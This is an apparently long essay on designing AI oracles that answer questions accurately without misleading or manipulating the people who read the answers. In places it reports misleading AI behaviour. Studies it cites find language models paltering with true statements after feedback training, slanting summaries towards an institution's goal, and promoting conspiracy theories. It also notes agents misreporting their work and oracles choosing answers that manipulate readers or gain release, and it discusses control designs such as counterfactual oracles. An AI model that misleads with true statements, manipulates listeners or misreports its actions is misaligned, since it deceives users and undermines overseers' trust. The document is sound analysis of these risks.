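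Say the patient asks, "Will this treatment work?" The oracle gives her a 60% chance of recovering, a 30% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance of getting worse. Before asking, she would have guessed 50%, 45% and 5%. The table shows three true answers and what she might believe after hearing each. The plain measure adds up the differences between her probabilities and the oracle's. The harm-weighted measure does the same but multiplies the difference for getting worse by ten.

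| Answer | Recover | Stay the same | Get worse | Plain distortion | Harm-weighted distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It works for about six patients in ten." | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| "It usually works, but it makes one patient in ten worse." | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Nobody can say for certain." | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The first answer makes her less worried about getting worse because she assumes, as Grice's cooperative hearers do, that the oracle would have mentioned a serious danger. The second makes her too hopeful, since "usually" suggests more than 60%. The third doesn't change her expectations.

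"Six patients in ten" is the best answer on the plain measure but the worst on the harm-weighted one. By that second measure, she would be better off hearing that nobody can say. "Six patients in ten" beats the warning only if an error about getting worse is weighted less than 1.5 times as heavily as any other error.

Using a standard formula doesn't avoid the choice. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare world models, gives the three answers 0.09, 0.03 and 0.06, the same order as the harm-weighted measure, even though it takes no account of harm. It compares probabilities by their ratio, so believing 2% when the truth is 10% is a fivefold error, whether the outcome is getting worse or the pills tasting of mint. A builder who picks this formula has decided that people care a lot about being wrong about unlikely outcomes, whatever those outcomes are.

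In this example, one more sentence could give all three figures and remove the problem. But real treatments have dozens of effects that differ in likelihood, severity and timing, and the patient has often already tried and failed to understand the leaflet that lists them all. The builder could weight the effects by how much they matter to her decision, but then the oracle has to know how she would weigh a recovery against the risk of getting worse.

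### Answers that make themselves true

To use any of these measures, the oracle has to predict how the listener will react to each possible answer, because *B*ₘ describes her state of mind. Yudkowsky saw a danger in this when he tried to restate Karnofsky's planner more formally. The restated system models the user and the universe, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the universe after each possible explanation, and uses those predictions to choose an explanation.

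He gives a slightly simplified version of an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system answers that he can't, that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will then kill himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

The forecast was correct only because he heard it. The truth now depends on the answer, so in the notation above, the oracle is minimizing *d*(*P*ₘ, *B*ₘ), and several answers may bring that to zero. Suppose the health minister asks whether a district will run out of malaria drugs next month, and the answer becomes public. If the oracle says "yes", clinics and families may hoard the drugs until none are left. If it says "no", nobody hoards and the supply lasts. Either answer would turn out to be accurate,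 so a measure of accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer the one that leaves people with medicine.

Yudkowsky points out that scoring the system on something else causes other problems. If its score depends on how good the outcome is for people, it might tell them something false because believing it would lead to a better outcome. If its score depends on how happy they are, it might try to persuade them to take drugs. He doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain. These are thought experiments about a system that searches very hard for the best-scoring answer, and a weaker system might never find such answers.

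### Keeping values fixed

In a short LessWrong post, Armstrong suggested a way to limit this. If someone could define the difference between human beliefs and human values, he wrote, an oracle could maximize the accuracy of people's beliefs about a question while keeping their values fixed or nearly fixed. He had in mind a boxed oracle that answers a single question and has many other constraints.

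He explained in the comments that he wanted this because most ways to stop an oracle from misleading people either require strict accuracy, which permits useless answers, or measure how people react, which rewards manipulation. His proposal also measures the reaction, but it limits how much an answer can change what the listener values. The oracle minimizes *d*(*P*, *B*ₘ) while keeping the difference between *V*₀, her values before the answer, and *V*ₘ, her values after it, below some small limit.

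Armstrong suggested that separating beliefs from values would make a safe oracle possible, but he half-jokingly took this as a reason to suspect that separating them won't be easy.

People's choices depend on both their beliefs and their values, so it is hard to infer either from what they choose. A patient who refuses the treatment may think there is a 10% chance of getting worse and count that as a loss of 60, or think there is a 20% chance and count it as a loss of 30. The expected loss is 6 either way, so her refusal doesn't reveal which is the case. Asking her helps, but the oracle then has to interpret her reply. A commenter asked a more basic question, which was why anyone should think the brain contains a function that gives each state of the world a number. The reply was that the brain clearly contains no such function, but that people do have fairly stable preferences between some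 outcomes, and that calling these "values" is useful at least as an approximation.

Another difficulty is that learning facts often changes what people want. After the patient hears about the one-in-ten risk, she may no longer want the treatment. This change should presumably be allowed, because she wanted the treatment only as a way to get better. But someone who learns how a farm keeps its pigs may come to care about pigs for the first time. Her beliefs are more accurate, but her values have also changed, so a strict version of the rule would forbid the oracle from telling her how the pigs are kept.

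The rule also doesn't exclude the disease example, because the man's belief that he will die soon turns out to be true and his values may not have changed. Armstrong claimed only that his proposal would remove part of the risk.

### A standard that looks only at the statement

The alternative is to leave the listener's reaction out of the score. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes standards based on what an AI system says rather than on how its statements affect people. It argues that tracing whether a statement harmed someone is slow and expensive, and misses people who never find out they were deceived.

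"Truthful AI" calls a system broadly truthful if it avoids lying, avoids using true statements to mislead, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. The paper supports this as a goal but argues that it is too vague to enforce, so its proposed standard only requires systems to avoid negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. An evaluator could show negligence by asking similar systems about the same hats and finding that almost all of them give more truthful answers.

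The standard concerns truth rather than honesty, which Evans and colleagues define as never asserting anything the system doesn't believe. A system's beliefs are hard to establish. Training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood might also produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehood.

Whether a statement meets the narrow standard doesn't depend on why the system made it or how any particular listener reacts to it. The system also almost never has to reveal anything. All three answers to the patient would therefore pass, including the one that leaves out the risk of getting worse. An oracle needs something beyond this standard to choose among the answers it permits.

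How listeners understand a statement still matters when it is ambiguous. Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world but doesn't have the largest volume, so "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain" is true on one reading and false on another. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading and weighting its score by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. If 80% of listeners would take "biggest" to mean tallest, the statement scores 0.8. So even this standard needs an interpretation map, this time for the answer.

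They deal with misleading truths mainly through follow-up questions, a procedure they call truthfulness amplification. The patient could ask the oracle whether she would change her mind if she researched the treatment for a day. Or, if an independent firm had built a public record of judging when AI systems mislead people, she could ask whether that firm would judge that the oracle had misled her. A truthful system that had misled her couldn't easily answer "no", and a refusal to answer ought to make her suspicious.

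The chance to ask follow-up questions seems to be an advantage of conversation over a single answer, but it helps only people who think to ask. To say whether a day's research would change the patient's mind, the oracle also has to know how she feels about a one-in-ten chance of getting worse. The firm's verdicts would depend on what its staff consider misleading. Someone still has to make these judgements, even if follow-up questions let the oracle's builders avoid writing them into a formula.

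### How often language models mislead with true statements

Most tests of deception in language models look for false statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 of these tests in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. All 50 tested for made-up content, nine tested for omissions, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading. They note that omissions are hard to test for because whoever writes the test has to specify what the model should have said.

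For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave each scenario six facts, three in favour and three against. Twelve language models, some of them the same model with reasoning turned on or off, then each wrote two summaries of every scenario. They wrote one under neutral instructions and the other on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to buy. No model was told to mislead anyone.

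Even with a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, but they changed the order and wording. Giannouris and colleagues compared each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and found that the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often in the summaries with a goal. The wording also moved towards the goal in all twelve cases. For example, a cost of up to $8,900 became "just $8,900". The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios, and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

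The scenarios are artificial, and a small language model judged the wording. Still, a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of these summaries. To detect the bias, the researchers had to decide which facts would matter to each recipient and which way each fact counted. They also average five kinds of distortion, including order and wording, with equal weight, but treat the result only as a rough summary. That is sensible, since a patient may care less about the order of the facts than about whether a risk sounds trivial.

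Training may encourage an AI to mislead people with true statements even when its instructions don't include an institution's goal. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. One form it examines is paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, as when an assistant praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk.

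One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In a simulated shop, the assistant had information about the products, while the customer could see only the prices. After the training, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, but paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, rose by 57.8%. It rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two other sets of questions.

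Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed the customers' decisions. Paltering lowered a decision's score by 0.49 before the training and by 0.89 afterwards, when it did more harm than unsupported claims. These figures come from a regression, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the effect. The models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, were also small by current standards, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, which developers of better assistants may try to avoid.

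People disagreed a lot about which answers were misleading. Agreement among the human raters was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge that labelled the answers matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of them agreed. So some cases are clear, but an oracle's builders couldn't expect to get a shared measure of distortion just by collecting ratings.

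*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about listeners. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, average belief rose by 11.9 points. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points.

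The instruction cut the share of clearly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. This is good evidence that a rule against false statements helps, but belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model selected suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

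The researchers had told the model to persuade people, which nobody would tell an oracle to do. Newer models also vary. When asked to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted them.

An AI checker may not solve this problem, because true statements can mislead language models too. *TruthTrap* gave nine models questions about Iran with hints that were true but pointed to a wrong answer, and the models' accuracy fell by 25% on average. The models often misjudged these hints when shown them alone, yet still used them in their final answers.

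A checker also needs a rule for when leaving something out counts as deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, an omission counts only if the agent knew a "material" fact and leaving it out would "reasonably leave the user with a false understanding". If an agent imports eight of ten files and reports that all ten went through, its report is false. If it reports only that it imported eight files, the judge has to decide whether the missing two were material. The number of missing files doesn't settle that, because they might be duplicates or one might be a patient's allergy record.

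## Oracle designs that need less interpretation

Several proposals reduce how much an oracle has to interpret by restricting the questions it accepts or the answers it gives. For example, an oracle that can answer only with a number can't put the good news first or leave out an allergy record. Other proposals keep ordinary language but move the interpreting into a separate system or into the preparation of the training data.

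### A single probability

The mildest restriction is to have the oracle accept only yes-or-no questions and return the probability of "yes". Its builders can then use a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the outcome. The patient who asked about a new treatment could ask whether she will recover and whether she will get worse, and the oracle would answer 60% and 10%. The builders wouldn't have to decide how much distortion to allow in a short answer.

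But she gets the 10% figure only if she thinks to ask for it. The oracle no longer chooses which effects to mention, so she has to. If the treatment has forty possible side effects, she has to ask about all of them or already know which ones to skip.

Shortening the answer doesn't make the question easier to interpret, because the oracle also has to count the same outcomes as "yes" that she does. Suppose the answer key counts patients as recovered when their blood tests come back normal, but she means well enough to go back to work. If 60% of patients have normal tests and only 40% are well enough to go back to work, the oracle's answer of 60% is correct by the answer key but 20 points too high for what she meant.

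### A second AI that does the interpreting

Builders could split the oracle into two parts. An interpreter would turn "Is there any coffee left?" into something like "Does the pot in this kitchen hold more than 150 millilitres of coffee?", and a predictor would answer only that second question. The predictor's score would not depend on how well it guessed what the asker meant.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no gain in security from this. They considered interpretation AI-complete, so the builders would still have a powerful AI to control. An interpreter with aims of its own could also mislead people through an honest predictor by choosing which question the predictor answers.

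Splitting the oracle into an interpreter and a predictor could still make mistakes easier to find. Suppose the interpreter picks the intended reading 90% of the time and the predictor gets 95% of precise questions right. Together they answer the intended question correctly about 85.5% of the time, but someone who reads the precise question before the answer could catch many of the interpreter's errors. She can do this when the precise question is about millilitres of coffee, but probably couldn't if it were about the concentrations of several hundred compounds.

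### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, address a different danger, that an oracle might choose its answers to influence the people who read them. They assume the worst, namely that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release and that the oracle would find it. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

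1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity *F*, such as the number of boxes of a malaria drug in a warehouse on 1 June.
2. The oracle writes down an answer *o*.
3. With a small probability, an erasure event *E* happens, and no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until 1 June, takes the true value from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

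The reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)². Only erased answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by reporting E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer.

Say that erasures happen once in a hundred times, and that without a published forecast the warehouse will hold either 400 or 600 boxes, with equal probability. Reporting 500 gives an expected reward of 0.01 × −100² = −100. Reporting 0, to start a panic, gives

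0.01 × −(½ × 400² + ½ × 600²) = −2,600.

The panic doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation, because it happens only when people read the answer, and then the reward is zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast almost perfectly what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. For the twentieth company, that was 6. An investor who asked what the company would earn would therefore be told 6, but once people had read the forecast, it would earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

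The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict *F* to things that people can specify carefully and fully. They point out that asking "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the reward system. Somebody must first decide which result counts as working. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

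Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that people believe is safe. For example, the list *L* might contain the companies on a stock exchange, with the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is presumably the chosen company's rank by performance over the following week. With 26 companies, the best choice earns 1, the third best 0.92 and the worst 0. The list and the reward define the question between them, so the oracle doesn't need to read any words at all.

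This limits what people can ask. If they trust messages of only five bits, the list can hold 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits, and splitting these between two oracles is safe only if people can check the first oracle's half before they run the second. Otherwise, two halves that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Because people act on the answer, they should also avoid questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely.

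Armstrong and O'Rourke think that a clever enough low-bandwidth oracle could even serve unspecified goals of the "We'll know it when we see it" kind. People could ask it to pick a research project from a list, then fund both that project and one chosen at random. They would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, and that judgement could be entirely subjective. Nobody would have to define success in advance, but the judges would still have to recognize it at the end, and the oracle would earn its reward by satisfying them. They might well prefer a project with an impressive demonstration after one year to one that would have led to a vaccine after ten.

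### Predicting only what a sensor will read

The automatic scorer in the counterfactual design reads a value from a fixed source, such as a stock register. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* expected engineers to start with a forecasting oracle that predicts only instrument readings. That design needs even less interpretation because the oracle is given no words to interpret.

This design is excellent when the asker wants to know the reading itself, as when an electricity company needs tomorrow's demand at each meter. But suppose a swimmer consults a forecast of the reading from a bacteria probe in a lake. Weed has grown over the probe, so tomorrow it will show a low count while the bacteria multiply around it. The oracle correctly predicts the low count and gets a top score. Its world model may well represent the weed, as the SmartVault's predictor could represent a hacked camera, but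 the oracle doesn't report the weed.

Its builders could add a component that answers questions and train it on facts their instruments can confirm. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), developers can reward true answers about the variables they observe, but the trained system may still be dishonest in situations unlike those in training. So training it on easily scored sensor readings doesn't ensure an honest answer to the swimmer's question.

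### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics seems to offer a precise language and an interesting range of questions. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) argued that the question-answering systems of the time varied too much in design to be good models for studying oracles. They proposed working on mathematical oracles instead, by combining computer algebra systems, which calculate results, with theorem provers, which prove general statements.

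In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone enters a statement in a formal language, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof. A small trusted program then checks every step. This program is the accuracy measure, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

However, people usually begin with a statement in English. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the person meant. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often automatic translation goes wrong, using 227 statements from university textbooks in algebra, analysis and topology. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed. It counted as faithful if it compiled and also scored at least 9 out of 10 from AI judges that compared it with the original.

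| Translator | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting help and feedback from Lean | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

For the first two rows, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had to agree, while GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two. On a random sample of another system's translations, the two-judge test agreed with a majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

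When GPT-5.2 used tools, 67 of its translations compiled but failed the test. People reviewed all 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, or 27% of all the translations that compiled. Feedback from Lean was the most useful tool and also produced most of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this feedback and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number judged faithful rose only from 45 to 127. A system that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can easily change the statement's meaning.

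The newest models seem to do much better than 83%. A further review found real errors in only 4 of their 54 rejected translations, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. But nobody checked the translations that the judge accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of the review, so it was partly checking its own work. The textbooks are also public, and both models may have trained on them. Their true error rate on such statements could be about 1% or several times that.

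One of the confirmed errors concerns a theorem about sets of square matrices. The textbook states that if a nonempty set of matrices is closed under multiplication and inverses, it contains the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. GPT-5.2's translation looks the same, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. The textbook's version relies on an unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

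People make such mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects the formal statements in a widely used set of test problems. One could not be proved because it was missing a pair of parentheses, and another, from a 1990 competition, included three helpful assumptions that the human contestants were not given.

Sometimes the English statement itself is wrong or incomplete. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 18 of the 227 statements were false as printed or had lost some context. A translator can follow the literal reading and copy a false statement, or follow the intended reading and repair it without saying so, and a judge might reject either. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal problem statements, distinguishes three sources of error: a bad translation of a clear statement, an original that leaves out details, and an original that doesn't say what its author intended.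 As an example of a statement that needed refining, it gives number 978 in a catalogue of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which turned out to need several extra conditions, including that a number *k* is greater than 3 and not a power of two.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. The proof settled one version of the problem, but the problem was worded so vaguely that nobody could tell whether Erdős had meant that version. Two days later Aristotle produced another formal proof, based on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, and the write-up treats the problem as fully solved. Lean could check each proof, but mathematicians had to decide which version counted as Problem 728.

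### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to keep ordinary language while giving the oracle no reason to mislead anyone. They proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues work out its mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Several of them belong to LawZero, an AI safety organisation that Bengio founded.

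Scientist AI deals in statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A query contains two statements, *x* and *y*, and the system returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true if *x* is. Training pushes this estimate towards

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *D*ₙ is the training data and *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior favours theories with short descriptions. For any consistent query there is one correct probability, and the training never rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers.

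The data need careful preparation. "Hello!" can't be true or false, so it is rewritten as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which can. Most sentences from books and websites are rewritten the same way. For example, the system learns that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the Society said this, whether or not the claim itself is true. Only direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of computations enter the data as plain facts.

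The design treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements with separate probabilities. During training, the system has to consider the truth of each claim in the data as one possible explanation of why someone made it. A user who wants to know about the world then asks about "X is true". If the design works, she gets a direct translator's answer, while a question about what people would say gets a human simulator's answer.

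Bengio and colleagues rely on what they call semantic anchoring to make the statement labelled "X is true" mean that X is true, and not that most people would say so. The same claim appears in paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the writings of many authors. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that one fact helps explain thousands of remarks and readings. A variable with a different meaning might match a few of them, but would need a longer description to fit them all, and the prior penalizes longer descriptions.

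This argument seems convincing for facts that people have measured often and discussed from many sides. It is weaker where measurements are scarce and most of the evidence is people repeating each other. Christiano's earlier example, in which predicting people's answers took a shorter description than translating the facts, also counts against it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that the system will learn the right meanings. They support this assumption by citing how well language models already handle language, and suggest testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They also say that their design only partly solves the ELK problem, and they specify what data preparation must achieve without giving a complete algorithm for it.

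For ambiguous statements, they ask that the system not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify it, and that it express any doubt about the meaning as uncertainty in its answer. As with the earlier 67% for the clean lake, the swimmer couldn't tell whether the doubt was about the state of the water or the meaning of "clean".

The 2025 proposal has a better method for using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks another AI's plans. The guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and blocks any plan that is too likely to violate at least one of them. Suppose the rule is to keep the lake clean, and the plan is to kill the bacteria with a chemical that leaves an oily film. The plan satisfies one meaning of "clean" and violates another, so the guardrail blocks it. This works because refusing is usually the safe choice when a rule's meaning is in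 doubt, but there is no equally safe answer to give someone who only wants information.

Value judgements mostly stay out of the factual statements. "Red is the best color" becomes a report of somebody's preference, and "Torture is wrong" can go into the data as something a person said. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the system would find the moral truth, if there is one. "The lake is clean" and "Zelenskyy wore a suit" are harder to classify, and whoever designs the data preparation has to decide whether they describe a definite property of the world.

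Published forecasts show how two careful designs can interpret the same question differently. Bengio and colleagues want a published forecast *q* to remain the system's forecast after it takes the effect of publishing *q* into account. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody saw a forecast, that value is 10.5, because

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The counterfactual oracle would answer 6. Each answer is correct by its own standard, so the investor has to know which standard the oracle uses. If several forecasts would make themselves true, as with the malaria drugs, the software around the predictor picks one by rules that people can inspect.

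### Who does the interpreting

| Design | What goes in | What determines the score | What comes out | Who interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | A yes-or-no question | The entry in the answer key | A probability | The writers of the question and the key |
| Separate interpreter | Any question | The facts, for the predictor; what people meant, for the interpreter | An answer to a precise question | The interpreter and anyone who checks it |
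| Counterfactual oracle | A fully specified quantity | The recorded value, if nobody reads the answer | A number | Whoever defines the quantity and its source |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | A list of answers | A reward based on later events | One item from the list | Whoever writes the list and judges the result |
| Sensor forecaster | Past readings | The next readings | Future readings | The reader |
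| Formal mathematics | A formal statement | The proof checker | A proof | Whoever translates the statement |
| Scientist AI | Statements in ordinary language | Closeness to the Bayesian posterior | A probability | The trained system, the people who prepare its data, and the asker |

Most of these designs move interpretation to the person who writes the question or reads the answer. The exceptions are the separate interpreter and Scientist AI, which accept almost any question and leave much of the interpreting to a machine that must have learned it from people.

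The designs that are easiest to score also accept the fewest questions. How much this matters depends on who is asking. A mathematician who can read Lean, or an engineer who wants a meter reading, loses very little. The swimmer can't pose her question about the lake in Lean, and a sensor forecaster predicts only the probe's reading. To use that prediction safely, she would have to know about the weed already, and she might have hoped to learn that sort of thing from the oracle.

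## How much of human values interpretation brings in

Every design that takes questions in ordinary language depends on someone, or something, that knows what people want. So it is tempting to conclude that an accurate oracle needs human values after all. But that could mean any of three things:

1. Information: the oracle needs to know what people value, at least well enough to work out what they are asking.
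2. Motive: something in the oracle has to make it answer the question as the asker meant it.
3. Sharing: the oracle has to value what people value, so that it prefers roughly the outcomes they prefer.

A person can know what someone means without wanting to respond faithfully to it. A fraudster who sells fake cancer cures knows exactly what his customers mean by "Will this help me?" and uses that knowledge to cheat them. A court interpreter who detests the defendant has both the knowledge and the motive to translate his testimony as he meant it, but she doesn't share his values.

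Most of the arguments from interpretation support only the claim that an oracle needs information. It has to know that a man with an empty mug wants a drink, how much a wrong guess would hurt him, and which omissions would mislead him, but it doesn't have to want him to have coffee. ELK's human simulator supports the claim that an oracle also needs a motive, because the simulator represents the true answer and still reports what a person would believe.

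The case for an oracle sharing human values comes mostly from Yudkowsky, who asked in *Dreams of Friendliness* whether an oracle would care enough about the consequences of its answers to warn people. Suppose a health minister asks for the cheapest way to rid a swamp of mosquitoes, and the answer is a pesticide that would also kill the fish a village lives on. To warn her, the oracle has to know that she would want to hear about the fish, and its builders must have designed it to mention such things, but it doesn't have to care about the village.

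Sharing human values matters more when the asker means harm. A commenter on the same essay imagined someone asking even a Friendly oracle how to take over the world and getting a plan that would work. Printing that plan would be terrible, but the answer would be accurate. An oracle doesn't need to share people's values to be accurate, but it does need to share them, or at least refuse some questions, to be good for the world.

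Yudkowsky also imagined an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those are quick to answer. Its motive for answering questions is slightly wrong, and it has the power to rearrange the universe. This is an argument for getting the motive right, but it applies only to a system that pursues goals outside the conversation.

### How much evaluation a question carries

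How much an oracle needs to know about human values depends on the question. It needs to know almost nothing about them to answer "What is the mass of Mars?" The asker's purpose affects how many digits she wants, but a communist and a libertarian would both accept 6.4 × 10²³ kilograms as correct.

The answer to "Who won the election?" depends on rules that people made. In 2016 Hillary Clinton received nearly 2.9 million more votes than Donald Trump, but Trump won because the Electoral College decides American presidential elections. Someone who thinks the rule is unfair can still agree about who won. The answer rarely depends on a disputed standard, but it did in Florida in 2000, where the official margin was 537 votes and a later review by news organizations found that the winner depended on which ballots were counted and how.

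"Is this drug safe?" is harder. Suppose a drug kills one in every 10,000 people who take it. If a million people take it for headaches, about 100 die, and hardly anyone would call it safe. If the same drug cures a million patients of an infection that would otherwise kill 30% of them, it saves about 300,000 and kills about 100, and most doctors would call it safe enough. More laboratory work wouldn't show where to draw the line for a drug that treats something in between, such as severe migraine. Calling a drug safe roughly means that its risk is worth accepting, so whoever writes the answer key has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

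The answer to "Which treatment would be best for me?" depends mostly on what the patient values. Suppose treatment A gives her three more years of life with constant nausea, and treatment B gives her two more years without it. If she values a year with nausea at a fraction *q* of a good year, A is worth 3*q* and B is worth 2, so A is better when *q* is above 2/3. The oracle may know both survival times exactly, but it can't get her value of *q* from medical research. It can still report the threshold and let her decide whether her *q* is above it. That answer is purely factual and probably more useful to her than a recommendation.

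| Question | What the answer key needs besides the physical facts | Could people with opposed values share the key? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mass of Mars? | A unit and a number of digits | Yes |
| Who won the election? | The electoral rules | Nearly always |
| Is this drug safe? | An acceptable level of risk | Only if they accept the same risk |
| Which treatment would be best? | The patient's preferences | Only if the key takes each patient's preferences as given |

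### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call "safe" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates, as do "cruel", "brave" and "polluted". "Good", "right" and "best" are thin concepts, because they evaluate something but describe very little about it. Bernard Williams brought the term "thick" into general use in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He observed that people apply thick words according to the facts, and that these words also give people reasons to act.

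If a thick concept is just a description with an evaluation attached, builders could separate the two. R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, held roughly this view of thick concepts. For "cruel", the description might be "causes suffering deliberately or with indifference", and the evaluation that this is bad. The answer key could then contain the description and leave readers to decide how bad it was.

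Williams and Putnam both doubted that anyone can make this separation. Putnam pointed out in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but weren't normally being cruel, and that someone can be very cruel without causing obvious pain. It isn't clear what neutral description would cover all the cruel acts and leave out the surgeons. On this view, someone who doesn't see the point of condemning cruelty wouldn't know how to apply the word to a new case.

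The other side can reasonably reply that a neutral description may exist even though nobody has found one, and that it may be long. Pekka Väyrynen argues instead that the evaluation isn't part of such a word's meaning, and that speakers usually convey it in context. For example, a man who sees nothing admirable in chastity can still say truthfully which of his friends are chaste.

An oracle's builders don't have to settle this dispute, because even if description and evaluation are inseparable, the oracle needs only information about people's values. Williams accepted that an anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community will call sacrilege by imagining its point of view, without adopting it. A language model that has read millions of remarks about cruelty is in a similar position. If Putnam is right, the builders can't give the oracle a short definition of "cruel", so it will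 have to learn the word from many human judgements.

An oracle that learns from those judgements can learn people's mistakes too. If the key says that an act is cruel when people would call it cruel, an oracle built in 1750 would probably have said that bear-baiting wasn't cruel. Anyone who thinks people were wrong about bear-baiting wants the key to follow something better than usage. On that view, defining cruelty as whatever people call cruel is as poor as defining a diamond as whatever a gemmologist would call one, although no test can settle whether an act is cruel in the way that testing a stone can settle whether it is a diamond.

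### The question that would need all of ethics

Yudkowsky's claim that some oracles must be "FAI-complete" has the form of a reduction, a standard argument in computer science which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. It goes like this:

1. An oracle answers any question in English correctly.
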